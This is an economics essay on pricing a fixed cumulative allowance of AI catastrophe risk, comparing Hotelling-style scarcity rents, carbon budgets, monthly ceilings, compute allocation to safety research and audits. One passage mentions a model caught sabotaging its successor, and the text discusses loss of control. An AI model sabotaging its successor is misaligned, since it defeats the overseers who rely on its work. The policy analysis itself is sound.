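The rent overtakes the value of survival only after 46 years. An observer who saw the total price rise by 2.6 percent a year couldn't tell that a fifth of the price was rent. In a society with no allowance, where the value of survival started at 100 and grew at 2.6 percent a year, the price after ten years would be 129.7, against 130.7 with the allowance. An observer could also make the opposite mistake, because a society that had never set a limit would appear to follow Hotelling's rule if its value of survival happened to grow at 5 percent a year.

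Climate economists have worked out the same kind of price for carbon. Van der Ploeg (2018), in *The safe carbon budget*, considers a world that limits its cumulative emissions to keep warming below 2 °C. The best carbon price is the sum of the future damage from a ton of carbon, which grows with world output (2 percent a year under his assumptions), and a charge for the shrinking budget, which grows at the real interest rate (4.4 percent). If governments ignored the damage and priced only the budget, the carbon price would rise faster. Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen, in *On Current and Future Carbon Prices in a Risky World*, add economic and climatic uncertainty and also find that counting damages as well as a temperature cap makes the carbon price higher and its growth slower.

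The carbon analogy leaves out the hazard correction. Burning a ton of carbon damages future output, but in van der Ploeg's model it doesn't risk ending the world, which would make the rest of the carbon budget useless.

### An allowance that is too loose

The scarcity rent exists only if the regulator would approve more risk than the allowance permits if there were no allowance. Suppose that companies' demand for risk is as in the earlier example, where the first point is worth $100 billion and demand reaches 0.2 points a year at a price of zero, that the value of survival is a constant $80 billion a point, and that the dangerous period lasts 20 years. With no allowance, a regulator who charges $80 billion a point approves 0.04 points a year, or 0.8 points in total.

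If the allowance is 1 point, it never binds, and 0.2 points remain at the end. The rent is zero, so Hotelling's rule doesn't affect the price of risk, which is just the value of survival and changes only when that value does. The regulator shouldn't cut the price to use up the remaining points, because every project it has refused would do more expected harm than good.

With an allowance of half a point, the regulator must refuse some projects that pass the $80 billion test. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the rent starts at $4.4 billion a point and reaches $11.9 billion after 20 years. The total price rises from $84.4 billion to $91.9 billion, about 0.4 percent a year, even though the allowance binds throughout.

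Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation shows how much risk a sensible planner might accept. It covers all man-made existential risks and sets today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year. With no allowance imposed, a planner who balances safety against consumption optimally leaves humanity a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. That is equivalent to 43 points of cumulative hazard from today onwards, so in the model an allowance of 10 points would bind but one of 51 points would not.

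The result depends on η, the term in the money discount rate that measures how quickly extra dollars lose their value. If η is 1 or less, the cumulative hazard grows without limit even under the best policy, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Any finite allowance would then bind at some point.

### How much survival is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts a dollar value on survival. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual output per person of about $85,000. A 1 percent risk of death for all 340 million Americans would cost them about $34 trillion. A release that used a tenth of a point of the risk allowance would have to bring benefits of $3.4 trillion to be worth it.

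These figures are hundreds of times larger than the prices in the invented examples. Multiplying every dollar amount in an example by the same factor doesn't change the draws, so the reasoning still holds. But if the benefits of AI don't grow by the same factor, most releases won't be worth the risk to survival, even without an allowance, and an allowance will bind only if it is very small.

Jones counts only people who are already alive. Adding one future generation as large as the present one triples the value of survival, because a newborn has about twice as much life ahead as the average American. His scenario also assumes that everybody dies. A loss of control that left people alive but powerless would need a different figure, and there is no market or safety regulation from which to derive one.

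His estimates of how much to spend on safety are less reliable than the $100,000 figure. In his baseline case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output each year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. That spending comes to about $134,000 a person over the decade, and the reduction in risk is worth about $33,000. The March 2025 draft seems to compare ten years of spending with a single year's consumption, which would understate the cost of safety by a factor of ten.

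### How the value of survival changes with wealth

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, safety is a luxury. Technology raises maximum consumption by 2 percent a year and makes the world more dangerous. The planner can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption, for example by banning risky processes or paying for pandemic detection. A poor society gives up nothing, because an extra dollar does a lot for its people and their future is worth less. As they grow richer, an extra dollar matters less and survival matters more, so they eventually start to pay for safety.

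The hazard therefore rises and then falls. In the simulation, with η set to 1.5, it peaks about 25 years from now at less than 0.2 percent a year. In the very long run, the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year and consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year, since people spend much of their new wealth on safety. Faster future growth makes the planner more careful now, because there is more to lose.

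If η is above 1, the welfare a person can get from consumption has an upper limit, so the value of survival, V, levels off when measured in welfare. But V keeps rising in dollars, because each extra dollar adds less welfare as consumption grows. If consumption grew by 2 percent a year and η were 1.5, V in dollars would eventually rise by 3 percent a year, and the price of risk would rise faster than incomes even without an allowance.

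Growiec and Prettner instead ask how large a one-time risk of extinction a planner would accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent a year. In their preferred case, with an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would accept a risk of 0.28 percent (one passage of their paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent). An η of 2 lowers the figure to about 0.001 percent, and an η of 1 raises it to 45 percent. If η is 0.7, they find that the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. They call their results "extremely sensitive" to η.

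Much of this sensitivity comes from an assumption about how good life is today. The results in Growiec and Prettner's tables require current consumption to be about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. Apparently, they measure consumption in dollars a year and treat a life on one dollar a year as worth nothing. With an η of 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 times a year's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set this ratio at 4, close to estimates based on what people pay for safety. Jones values the life of a person with about 40 years left at $10 million, which implies a ratio of about 4.5. Using a ratio of 4 in Growiec and Prettner's formula changes the answers a great deal.

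| η | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 4 times a year's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 11% |

The right-hand column still varies with η, but by a factor of 6 rather than 40,000. It also depends on the growth AI would bring. If growth rose to only 5 percent a year, the 21 percent would fall to 9 percent. These are break-even figures for a single bet, so they overstate the risk a careful planner would choose. A planner who could get the same growth at half the risk would do so. A 40 percent risk is above the break-even level in two of the three rows, so an allowance of 51 points could easily be too loose to matter.

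Faster growth raises the loss from a catastrophe as well as the reward for taking the risk. With an η of 1, Growiec and Prettner calculate that people facing a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction would give up 71 percent of their consumption every year to remove it if AI made the economy grow at 5 percent, and 91 percent if it grew at 40 percent. Growiec and Prettner's high starting value of life inflates both numbers, but the share would rise with growth at a lower value too.

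### When people expect more danger

The value of survival also depends on how dangerous people expect the future to be. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the risk of extinction always makes people less patient, while the risk of an individual's death need not. A selfish person discounts the future for both risks, since either death or extinction would end their consumption. A family that cares about its descendants can make up for individual deaths by having children. If the family's size stays constant, only the risk that everybody dies at once adds to its discount rate. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will invest less in preventing it.

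This is true of a single point of risk. If welfare is constant and ρ is 2 percent, the future is worth 1/(0.02 + h) years of welfare, which is 48 years at a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year and 33 years at 1 percent. Removing one point is therefore worth less in the more dangerous world. But a safety measure usually removes a share of the danger, not a fixed number of points. Cutting this year's hazard by a tenth gains 0.005 years of welfare in the safer world and 0.033 in the more dangerous one, about seven times as much. So the paradox doesn't justify spending less on safety as the danger grows, at least at these levels of risk.

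A smaller allowance makes survival today more valuable. Suppose that, once the dangerous period is over, the future is worth 50 years of present welfare. If people expect to use 51 points soon, they have a 60 percent chance of reaching that future, so survival today is worth about 30 years. If the allowance is 10 points, it is worth about 45. A smaller allowance therefore raises the price of risk both by adding scarcity rent and by giving people more to lose.

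### A fixed total or a weighing of costs and benefits

The two parts of the price correspond to two approaches to regulating risk, which Dietz and Venmans (2017) distinguish in climate policy. A cost-benefit analysis determines the right amount of warming by weighing the damage from emissions against the cost of cutting them. A cost-effectiveness analysis takes a climate goal as given and looks for the cheapest way to meet it. A regulator who uses only cost-benefit analysis never sets an allowance, so the scarcity rent is always zero. If the regulator uses only cost-effectiveness analysis, the price leaves out the value of survival and consists entirely of scarcity rent.

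AI policy has so far moved towards fixed limits on risk, but not towards a fixed total. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI commits companies to set measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that when the severity of a harm is hard to quantify, a company should describe the scenario in words and limit its probability. A company can set such a limit without putting a dollar value on human survival.

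Van der Ploeg argues for a fixed budget in climate policy. A temperature target is clear and easy to communicate. Governments can agree on the size of the budget without first settling how much the welfare of future generations should count, although that question still affects how quickly they should use it. And estimates of climate damage tend to be too low, because they leave out tipping points at higher temperatures.

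For AI, the argument from disputed values is even stronger. The acceptable risk in the table above ranges from 11 to 67 percent, depending on a parameter for how much people care about extra consumption. A company that wants to release a model can therefore cite respectable economics for almost any level of risk. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks. Announcing a total allowance in advance makes it harder for them to argue for a higher limit each time a profitable model is ready.

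The best argument against a fixed total is that a number chosen without weighing costs and benefits will be wrong, and that the error has serious consequences. A loose total does nothing, and a tight one blocks projects whose benefits exceed their expected harm. Whoever picks the total also makes a judgment about the value of survival, but doesn't state it, so nobody can check it. And if the facts change, for example because AI turns out to cure more diseases than expected, a cost-benefit analysis will take that into account, while a fixed total won't.

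In the example with an allowance of half a point, the regulator charges $80 billion per point of survival. If that is what survival is worth, the price alone yields net benefits of $5.1 billion in present value over 20 years, and adding the allowance reduces them by $0.7 billion, or 13 percent. If survival is actually worth $100 billion a point, none of the projects should have passed, and the allowance cuts the resulting loss from $5.1 billion to $2.2 billion. If it is worth only $60 billion a point, the allowance blocks still more good projects and costs $4.1 billion.

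The allowance therefore insures against undervaluing survival, and it is worth having only if undervaluing survival is more likely or more harmful than overvaluing it. Van der Ploeg makes this kind of claim about tipping points. The companies that supply most of the evidence about AI's dangers also profit from the releases, which is a reason to expect estimates of the harm to be too low.

Someone who prefers cost-benefit analysis can answer that the regulator should correct for this bias by raising the value of survival. Van der Ploeg considers the equivalent for carbon, which is to raise the estimate of damages until the temperature stays within its limit. The price then starts higher and rises more slowly than with a separate charge for the budget. For AI, this would work if the regulator knew how large the bias was. If it doesn't, the higher price could still let through more risk than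 anyone meant to accept, because companies' demand for risk might exceed what the regulator expected and only the allowance limits the total.

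## Which releases pass, early and late

A regulator with a fixed allowance should approve a release if its benefit per point of risk is at least the price of risk on the release date. Suppose the allowance is 1 point, the discount rate is 10 percent a year and the price starts at $100 billion a point. The price then reaches $133 billion in year 3 and $161 billion in year 5. The table lists five invented releases. Their benefits are net of the expected harm from a catastrophe, so the price is entirely scarcity rent. The allowance is small enough that the regulator can ignore the correction for survival.

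| Release | Year | Draw (points) | Benefit ($ billion) | Benefit per point | Price that year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 30 | 150 | 100 | passes |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 32 | 80 | 100 | fails |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | 45 | 150 | 133 | passes |
| D | 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 161 | passes |
| E | 5 | 0.4 | 44 | 110 | 161 | fails |

A, C and D together use exactly 1 point, and their benefits are worth $125.9 billion in present value. E fails, although its benefit of $110 billion a point would have been enough in year 0. C would also fail if its company delayed it until year 5 without improving it.

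A benefit in year 5 is worth less today than the same benefit in year 0, but the release uses just as much of the allowance. This is why the regulator approves weaker releases in earlier years, though E's company may complain. Discounted to year 0, E's $44 billion is worth $27.3 billion, or $68 billion a point, which is less than B's $80 billion. The discounted figures for A, D and C are $150 billion, $124 billion and $113 billion a point. Comparing each release's benefit per point with a rising price is therefore the same as comparing its discounted benefit per point with a constant $100 billion.

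With so few releases, the regulator approves the same three at any starting price between about $80 billion and $113 billion. But to choose a price in that range, it has to know in year 0 that D is coming. If it expected only the other four releases, its best plan would be A, B and C, and it would set the price below $80 billion to let B through. When D arrived in year 5, only 0.1 points would be left. A, B and C would be worth $95.8 billion, $30 billion less than A, C and D.

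### Later releases may use more of the allowance

The test becomes stricter every year, but society doesn't necessarily take most of its risk early. In this example, the draws grow from 0.2 points in year 0 to 0.5 in year 5 because larger and better projects arrive. In the earlier example, where the allowance lasted 16 years and companies proposed the same kinds of projects each year, draws fell every year.

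Let r be the discount rate, g the yearly growth in a typical project's benefit per point, and n the yearly growth in the number of projects. The price then outgrows the benefits by r − g a year. If each percent by which it does so cuts draws by ε percent, draws grow at about

n − ε(r − g)

a year. With a discount rate of 10 percent, benefits that grow by 4 percent and an ε of 1, draws rise if the number of projects grows by more than 6 percent a year, and fall otherwise.

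In Gan's AI takeoff scenario, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, while the discount rate is only 3 percent a year. If the number of worthwhile projects grew at a rate similar to that of compute, a regulator following Hotelling's rule would save most of the allowance for later.

### When waiting pays

B fails in year 0, but its company can try to make it safer. Suppose that safety work halves its hazard by year 3 and leaves its benefit at $32 billion. B then uses 0.2 points of the allowance, for a benefit of $160 billion a point. This is above the year-3 price of $133 billion, so B passes. Its benefit per point has grown by 26 percent a year, while the price has grown by 10 percent. If both had grown by 10 percent a year, B's benefit per point would have stayed below the price, at $106 billion in year 3 and $129 billion in year 5, and B would never have passed.

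Delay is therefore worthwhile when a release's benefit per point grows faster than the discount rate. This condition is exact only for a release that just meets the price. A's benefit per point is well above the price, so postponing A costs more per point. A one-year delay reduces the present value of A's benefit by $2.7 billion. At a starting price of $100 billion a point, the delay has to cut A's draw by 0.027 points, or 13.6 percent, to make up for that. A release that just meets the price needs a cut of only 9.1 percent.

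A release that passes today may still be worth delaying. If B's hazard kept halving every three years, B would first pass after about 1.6 years, but its benefit would then barely cover the price of its risk. The surplus would be worth $4.0 billion in present value in year 3 and $8.6 billion in year 8, the best date. As in Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for a single reward, the company should wait as long as the surplus grows faster than the discount rate.

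Two effects of delay can reverse these results. First, delay may lose benefits for good. Suppose a model brings the same benefit in each of five years, until a successor replaces it on a fixed date. Releasing it a year late loses the whole first year's benefit, which is 24 percent of the total present value, compared with 9 percent if the benefits were only postponed. Second, delay keeps older models in service, and they may be dangerous too. If B would replace an older model that uses 0.05 points a year, waiting three years uses up 0.15 points, three quarters of what the safety work saves.

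### How much to spend on safety

Each point saved is worth the current price, so safeguards that cut C's draw by 0.05 points are worth up to $6.7 billion in year 3. The same saving on D is worth up to $8.1 billion in year 5. Both amounts equal $5 billion in present value, so the regulator has no reason to favor safeguards on early releases over those on late ones.

The value of research that makes all later models safer depends on how much risk is still to come. Suppose a research programme would cut every later release's draw on the allowance by 10 percent. If it finishes after A's release but before C's, it saves 0.08 points, worth $8 billion in present value. If it finishes between C's release and D's, it saves 0.05 points, worth $5 billion. If it finishes after D's release, it saves nothing.

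*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* makes the same point in more detail. In its model, a laboratory starts with 50 percent of its compute in research on stronger models, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. At full speed, the laboratory runs the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's example. A regulator then moves compute from customers to safety research, but customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

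If the laboratory keeps the safety share constant, this budget raises it to 14.8 percent and lowers the risk to 57.7 percent. If the laboratory spends the same budget mostly at the beginning, the risk falls to 51.0 percent. In that case, the laboratory starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway through the capability range. The constant share removes 53 of the original 139 points, and the early spending removes 67, or 28 percent more for the same loss to customers.

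In this model, early safety research protects more of the later models, and customers lose less because they give up compute while the laboratory has little of it and its models are still weak. Later research could be better only if stronger models raised the productivity of safety work more than 3.2-fold over the takeoff.

By the same calculation, at the constant share of 14.8 percent, avoiding one more point means a loss equal to 0.38 percent of the takeoff's customer services if customers give up the compute. If the compute comes from capability research instead, the loss is 0.51 percent if customers could use all of that compute once the takeoff ends, because slower research then delays a large improvement in their service. If they couldn't use it, the loss is 0.29 percent.

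If those services were worth $1 trillion, an invented figure, 0.38 percent of their value would be $3.8 billion per point of risk removed. At a price of $100 billion a point, the regulator should require much more safety research before it refuses a release. But safety research in this model removes a share of the hazard rather than a fixed number of points, so it looks cheap partly because the scenario is so dangerous. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, the same research would remove about a fifth as many points, and each would cost 1.8 percent of the services' value.

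### Charging for a model's whole life

A release can add hazard long after it happens, because people keep using the model. Suppose C uses 0.1 points when its company trains and releases it in year 3, and another 0.05 points in each of the next four years.

| Year | Draw (points) | Price ($ billion a point) | Charge ($ billion) | Charge in present value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 133.1 | 13.3 | 10 |
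| 4 | 0.05 | 146.4 | 7.3 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 161.1 | 8.1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 177.2 | 8.9 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 194.9 | 9.7 | 5 |

The charge for the same draw rises each year, but discounting cancels the rise exactly, so the timing of the hazard doesn't affect the present value of the charges. For C, that present value is $30 billion, the starting price of $100 billion a point times the 0.3 points C uses in total. A regulator can therefore add up all the hazard a release will cause, multiply it by the starting price and compare the result with the discounted benefits.

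If the regulator counted only the 0.1 points in year 3, C would seem to need $13.3 billion of benefit to pass, when it needs $39.9 billion. The error is largest for models that stay in service longest.

The regulator can apply the same test every year to models already in service. For example, a model that uses 0.05 points a year and earns $8 billion a year earns $160 billion a point. It passes in year 4 but fails in year 5, when the price reaches $161 billion, so the company should withdraw it even though it is no more dangerous than before.

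The regulator should count only the net hazard that a release adds. Suppose a new model uses 0.1 points on release and 0.03 a year for five years, and replaces an older one that would have used 0.05 a year over the same period. The new model uses 0.25 points in total and saves 0.25, so the regulator should charge nothing for it.

Withdrawing a model doesn't end its hazard if somebody else has a copy. The charge should therefore include the expected draw from stolen copies and from distillation, in which other companies train rival models on the original's outputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that theft and distillation are hard to account for when assessing a company's risk over only the next period, and that such assessments may give companies too little reason to do long-run safety research. Charging for lifetime hazard would address both problems in principle, but assessors would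 have to forecast many years of use.

### Releases that come in lumps

The price test works well when each release uses a tiny part of the allowance, but it can fail when releases are large. Suppose the safety work on B succeeds, so B is available in year 3 with a draw of 0.2 points. Its discounted benefit is $24.0 billion, or $120 billion a point. B then ranks behind A (150) and D (124) but ahead of C (113).

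A regulator who approves releases in this order takes A, D and B, which use 0.9 points and are worth $116.1 billion. That leaves 0.1 points, too few for C, which needs 0.3. Approving A, C and D instead would use the full 1 point and be worth $125.9 billion. C is worth less per point than B, but it uses all 0.3 points left after A and D, while B uses only 0.2.

No starting price results in only A, C and D passing. At any price low enough for C, B passes as well, so the four releases together need 1.2 points. At any higher price, C fails and 0.1 points remain unused. The regulator has to compare whole combinations, which is easy with a handful of candidates.

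The loss from ranking releases by benefit per point can't exceed the value of the unused allowance. Here the unused allowance is 0.1 points, worth $11.3 billion at $113 billion a point, and the actual loss is $9.8 billion. If no release used more than a hundredth of the allowance, the loss would be at most about 1 percent of the total benefit.

With staged access, the company could give C to a third of its users. If both the draw and the benefit also fall to a third, C uses the last 0.1 points of the allowance and adds $11.3 billion. The total rises to $127.4 billion, more than any combination of whole releases can bring.

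In practice, the draw and the benefit are unlikely to shrink in the same proportion. Training a stronger model is dangerous even if nobody outside the company uses it. With the lifetime draws in the previous table, C uses 0.1 points on release and 0.2 in service, so serving a third of the users would still use 0.17 points, more than is left in the allowance. But the company could start with the users who gain the most. If a third of the users got half of the benefit for a third of the risk, the total would reach $133.0 billion.

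### A separate price every month

A monthly ceiling gives each month its own price of risk, and an annual ceiling does the same for each year. The annual ceiling suits the five releases better. Suppose the regulator allows a sixth of the 1 point in each of years 0 to 5 and permits partial releases.

Companies use a sixth of a point in each of years 0, 3 and 5, and nothing in the other years. That is only half of the total allowance, and the benefits are worth $64.5 billion. An extra point would be worth $150 billion in year 0 or 3, $200 billion in year 5, and nothing in year 1, 2 or 4. A safeguard that reduces risk in year 4 has no value under this ceiling, but the same reduction in year 5 would let people use more of D.

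Raising the ceiling to 0.5 points a year makes room for D, but A and B together need 0.6 points in year 0, so the regulator can approve only one of them in full. B brings $2 billion more than A but uses twice as much risk. Since unused risk lapses at the end of the year, the regulator approves B. B, C and D then use 1.2 points, which is more than the allowance.

Gan studies what happens when a regulator promises both a ceiling and a deadline. In his model, a laboratory divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later model. The ceiling is the 4.92 points a month mentioned earlier. The deadline requires the laboratory to reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that China can't overtake it. The regulator must make both promises before it knows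 how productive safety research is.

Without any safety research, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 282 points a month, 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory has to halve that hazard 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research, or about 17 months in total. The deadline leaves 30 months, so the two promises are compatible only if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.57 times the fitted value.

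Gan then describes a plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and develops nothing stronger. Its compute quadruples over that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed development with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Customers receive no service until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. The risk is 8 percent if productivity is only 0.69 times the fitted value, and 2 percent if it equals that value.

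If the regulator could be sure of the fitted productivity, the laboratory would need to spend only 7.5 months on safety research at the start and could keep serving customers afterwards. Customers would lose only 4.1 percent of five years of services, and the risk would be 8 percent.

A laboratory can also keep to the same monthly ceiling and deadline while taking far more risk. In another of Gan's simulations, it develops models as usual until it reaches the ceiling, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute to safety research. At the fitted productivity, it finishes 12 months late with a 64.5 percent risk. It uses 104 points, compared with 2 under the plan that starts with a year of safety research. An allowance of 51 points would rule out this behaviour.

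The 64.5 percent figure overstates what a sensible company would do under a ceiling, because the simulated laboratory never prepares for it. A company that expected the limit would start safety research earlier to avoid slowing down later. But it would do so to protect its schedule, and would have no reason to cut its hazard below the ceiling. Under an allowance, every point it saves has value, even in the early months.

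Gan suggests that a limit on cumulative hazard would bound the probability of catastrophe directly, but notes that it would face the same conflict with the deadline. If safety research turned out to be weak, the laboratory would use up its points before it finished, and the regulator would have to break its promise on either the limit or the deadline.

### Slowing down early or late

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down matters most late in the takeoff, when moving too quickly is more dangerous and time is more valuable because smarter AI systems can help with safety research and government. Its main objection to rules that fix how a company divides its compute, such as a minimum share for customers, is that most of the time they add comes at fairly low levels of capability.

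Gan's scenario favours the opposite timing. An extra month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of the hazard still ahead, but the laboratory must keep its current model running for that month. At the start, 139 points lie ahead and the current model adds 0.2 points a month, so an extra month removes about 11 points on balance. This benefit shrinks as the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead. From month 15.9 onwards, an extra month adds more hazard than it removes, although most of the hazard comes in the last three months.

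The disagreement depends partly on whether speed is dangerous. In Gan's model, a step's hazard doesn't depend on how fast it is taken, but the AI Futures Project's worry about moving too quickly suggests that rushing a step makes it more dangerous. If so, slowing down late would reduce risk even without new safety knowledge.

The best time to pause also depends on how well safety research carries over to stronger models. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves compute from capability research to safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, it is still best to pause at the beginning. If half of the early knowledge stops working on the final models, the best time to start moves only to month 2. With both changes, it moves to month 9, and the pause lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent if it starts at the beginning. So the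 AI Futures Project's argument about smarter AI systems can justify waiting until the middle of the takeoff, but the benefit in this model is small.

Gan also compares rules that each delay development by a year. The table gives the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, from a starting risk of 75 percent. Under the compute shares rule, customers and safety research each get a fixed minimum share of compute. Under the research lag rule, the laboratory cannot use its newest models for AI research.

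| How safety research works | Compute shares | Monthly ceiling | Research lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main scenario | −58.6 | −10.5 | −6.8 |
| Half as productive | −34.7 | +20.8 | +6.4 |
| Productivity triples over the takeoff | −63.2 | −65.0 | −18.9 |
| Half of the knowledge carries over | −47.2 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Output grows with the amount of compute | −70.9 | −73.7 | −36.0 |

The ceiling beats the fixed shares in only two of these cases, by less than 3 points, and does far worse in the others. It can raise the risk, because a laboratory that learns slowly spends many extra months just below the ceiling. The fixed shares work well because they put resources into safety research from the first month.

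This comparison is unfair to the AI Futures Project in one respect. The group prefers a well-run system of risk assessments, in which a company that caught a model sabotaging its successor would stop using that model until it had a fix. It also expects companies to choose safer but more expensive designs. Gan's model includes neither response. The ceiling in the table is the simple version, in which the laboratory doesn't slow down until it reaches the limit. The group itself gives a reason to slow down earlier, which is that a rival has less to steal from a laboratory with weaker models.

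A monthly ceiling can also force a pause to start at the wrong time. In the version of Gan's scenario where the best pause starts in month 9, a looser ceiling of 15 points a month would rule out that pause, because 12 months of research at that stage can't bring the final months under the limit. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. The best of them leaves a 32 percent risk instead of 27 percent and uses about 7 more points of the allowance.

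## When the allowance is revised, refilled or no longer needed

The price paths so far assume that the regulator knows the total allowance from the start and keeps to it, but neither is likely for AI. A government may tighten the limit after an accident, auditors may find that an old model was more dangerous than recorded, and researchers may invent a way to make releases safe. Any of these events would immediately change the price of risk.

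In the earlier example, the allowance is 1 point, the discount rate is 5 percent and the price starts at $44.9 billion a point, all of it scarcity rent. In year 5, the price is $57.6 billion and 0.51 points remain. If the regulator then unexpectedly cuts the allowance by 0.25 points, it has to raise the price to $68.1 billion, because companies would use up the rest too soon at the old price. The price then grows at 5 percent a year again, because the regulator can still move points between the remaining years and has the same reason as before to equalise their discounted value. If the regulator adds 0.25 points instead, the price drops and then grows at the same rate.

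| Change in year 5 | Allowance left (points) | Price ($ billion a point) | Draw (points a year) | Allowance runs out in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 57.6 | 0.085 | 16.0 |
| Cut of 0.25 points | 0.26 | 68.1 | 0.064 | 12.7 |
| Addition of 0.25 points | 0.76 | 50.3 | 0.099 | 18.7 |

Nearly all of the loss from the cut comes from having fewer points, and the surprise itself adds little. The benefits over the whole period are worth $48.6 billion in present value with the cut, compared with $60.8 billion without it. If the regulator had known from the start that it had only 0.75 points, the benefits would have been worth $48.9 billion.

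### What an audit can find

An unrecorded draw has the same effect as a cut in the allowance. If auditors discover in year 5 that a stolen copy of a model has used 0.25 points, the price jumps to $68.1 billion. If they discover it in year 10, when 0.16 points remain on record, companies have exceeded the allowance by 0.09 points. The regulator can then approve nothing more, and each month that older models stay in service adds to the excess. Early audits are therefore worth much more than late ones.

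An audit may also show that the method of measurement was wrong. Suppose auditors find in year 5 that every release has used 50 percent more points than its assessors estimated. Companies have then used 0.74 points rather than 0.49, and future releases will also use 50 percent more than expected. The price per point falls from $57.6 billion to $48.8 billion, because every project now brings less benefit per point. But the test for each release becomes stricter. A release estimated at 0.1 points under the old method needed $5.8 billion of benefit to pass. It now needs $7.3 billion, because it uses 0.15 points.

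Errors of this kind will probably be underestimates. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to conclude that their AI systems aren't dangerous, and says it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this pressure. A regulator who agrees should raise the assessors' estimates now rather than wait for an audit, because when an error is discovered, only the part that nobody could have foreseen should change the price.

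### The rule holds on average

Now suppose the regulator knows that the allowance will be revised in year 5 and thinks a 0.25-point cut and a 0.25-point addition are equally likely. The best price starts at $45.8 billion a point and grows by 5 percent a year to $58.8 billion. It then jumps to $67.6 billion after a cut or falls to $50.1 billion after an addition, and these two prices average $58.8 billion. If the average were higher than the price just before the news, the regulator would gain by saving more points until the news arrived, and if it were lower, the regulator would gain by using more points beforehand.

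Hotelling's rule still applies to the expected price, although the actual price never follows the smooth path. An economist who compared only the prices in years 0 and 5 would find growth of 7.8 percent a year after a cut or 1.8 percent after an addition, and in either case might conclude that the regulator had ignored the rule. A cut raises the price by more than an equal addition lowers it, which gives the regulator a reason to save a little more of the allowance, so the starting price is slightly above $44.9 billion.

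Mining has the same problem, since nobody knows how much ore is still undiscovered. In *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022), Ekeland, Schlenker and colleagues solve a model that Kenneth Arrow and Sheldon Chang proposed in 1982. An owner has known reserves and an unexplored area that contains an unknown number of equal-sized deposits. Searching costs a fixed amount per unit of area. The best plan is to wait until the known reserves fall to a critical level, then search as fast as possible until the owner finds a deposit or has searched the whole area.

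The price can rise or fall when the search ends. If the owner finds a deposit quickly, most of the area is still unexplored, so the future looks better than expected and the price falls. If the owner finds one only after a long search, little is left to explore, so the price rises even though the owner now has more ore. Some earlier studies of the model had claimed that a discovery always lowers the price. Ekeland and colleagues prove that the expected price rises at the interest rate from one search to the next.

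Exploration may also make recorded prices rise more slowly than the interest rate. When the unexplored area runs out, the price jumps up one last time. Records from a period when exploration is still going on can't include that jump, so their average growth is below the interest rate. For AI, this effect works against the correction for survival, which makes the rent grow faster than the discount rate in the futures where people are alive to record it.

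Safety research resembles this kind of exploration. Suppose a laboratory has a list of untested ideas, any of which might cut the draws of later releases. If the first idea works, the laboratory gains a safeguard and still has many ideas to test, so the price of risk falls. If only the last idea works, the price can rise because no ideas are left. In the mining model, the critical level of known reserves also rises as the unexplored area shrinks, which suggests that a regulator with few untested ideas should start on the next one while it still has plenty of points. But the model assumes that the owner knows the size of the area and the chance of finding a deposit in each part of it, and can explore it instantly. Nobody knows how many good safety ideas remain, and testing one takes months.

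How much the price jumps depends on demand. In Ekeland and colleagues' model, once there is nothing left to explore, the price is proportional to R^(α−1), where R is the remaining stock and α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly extra ore loses its value. If α is one half, losing half the stock raises the price by 41 percent, and losing three quarters doubles it. In the example above, the regulator lost about half of its remaining points, but the price rose by only 18 percent because no project was worth more than $100 billion a point.

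### When somebody finds a safe method

A method that makes releases safe is a substitute for the allowance, as solar power is for coal, and economists call it a backstop technology. Suppose companies can remove the risk from any release at a cost of $70 billion for each point avoided. No company will then pay more than that for a point of the allowance. If everybody knows about the method from the start, the price should reach $70 billion just as the last point is used. It therefore starts at $40.6 billion instead of $44.9 billion, and the allowance runs out after 10.9 years instead of 16. After that, companies use the safe method for any release that brings in at least $70 billion per point of risk avoided.

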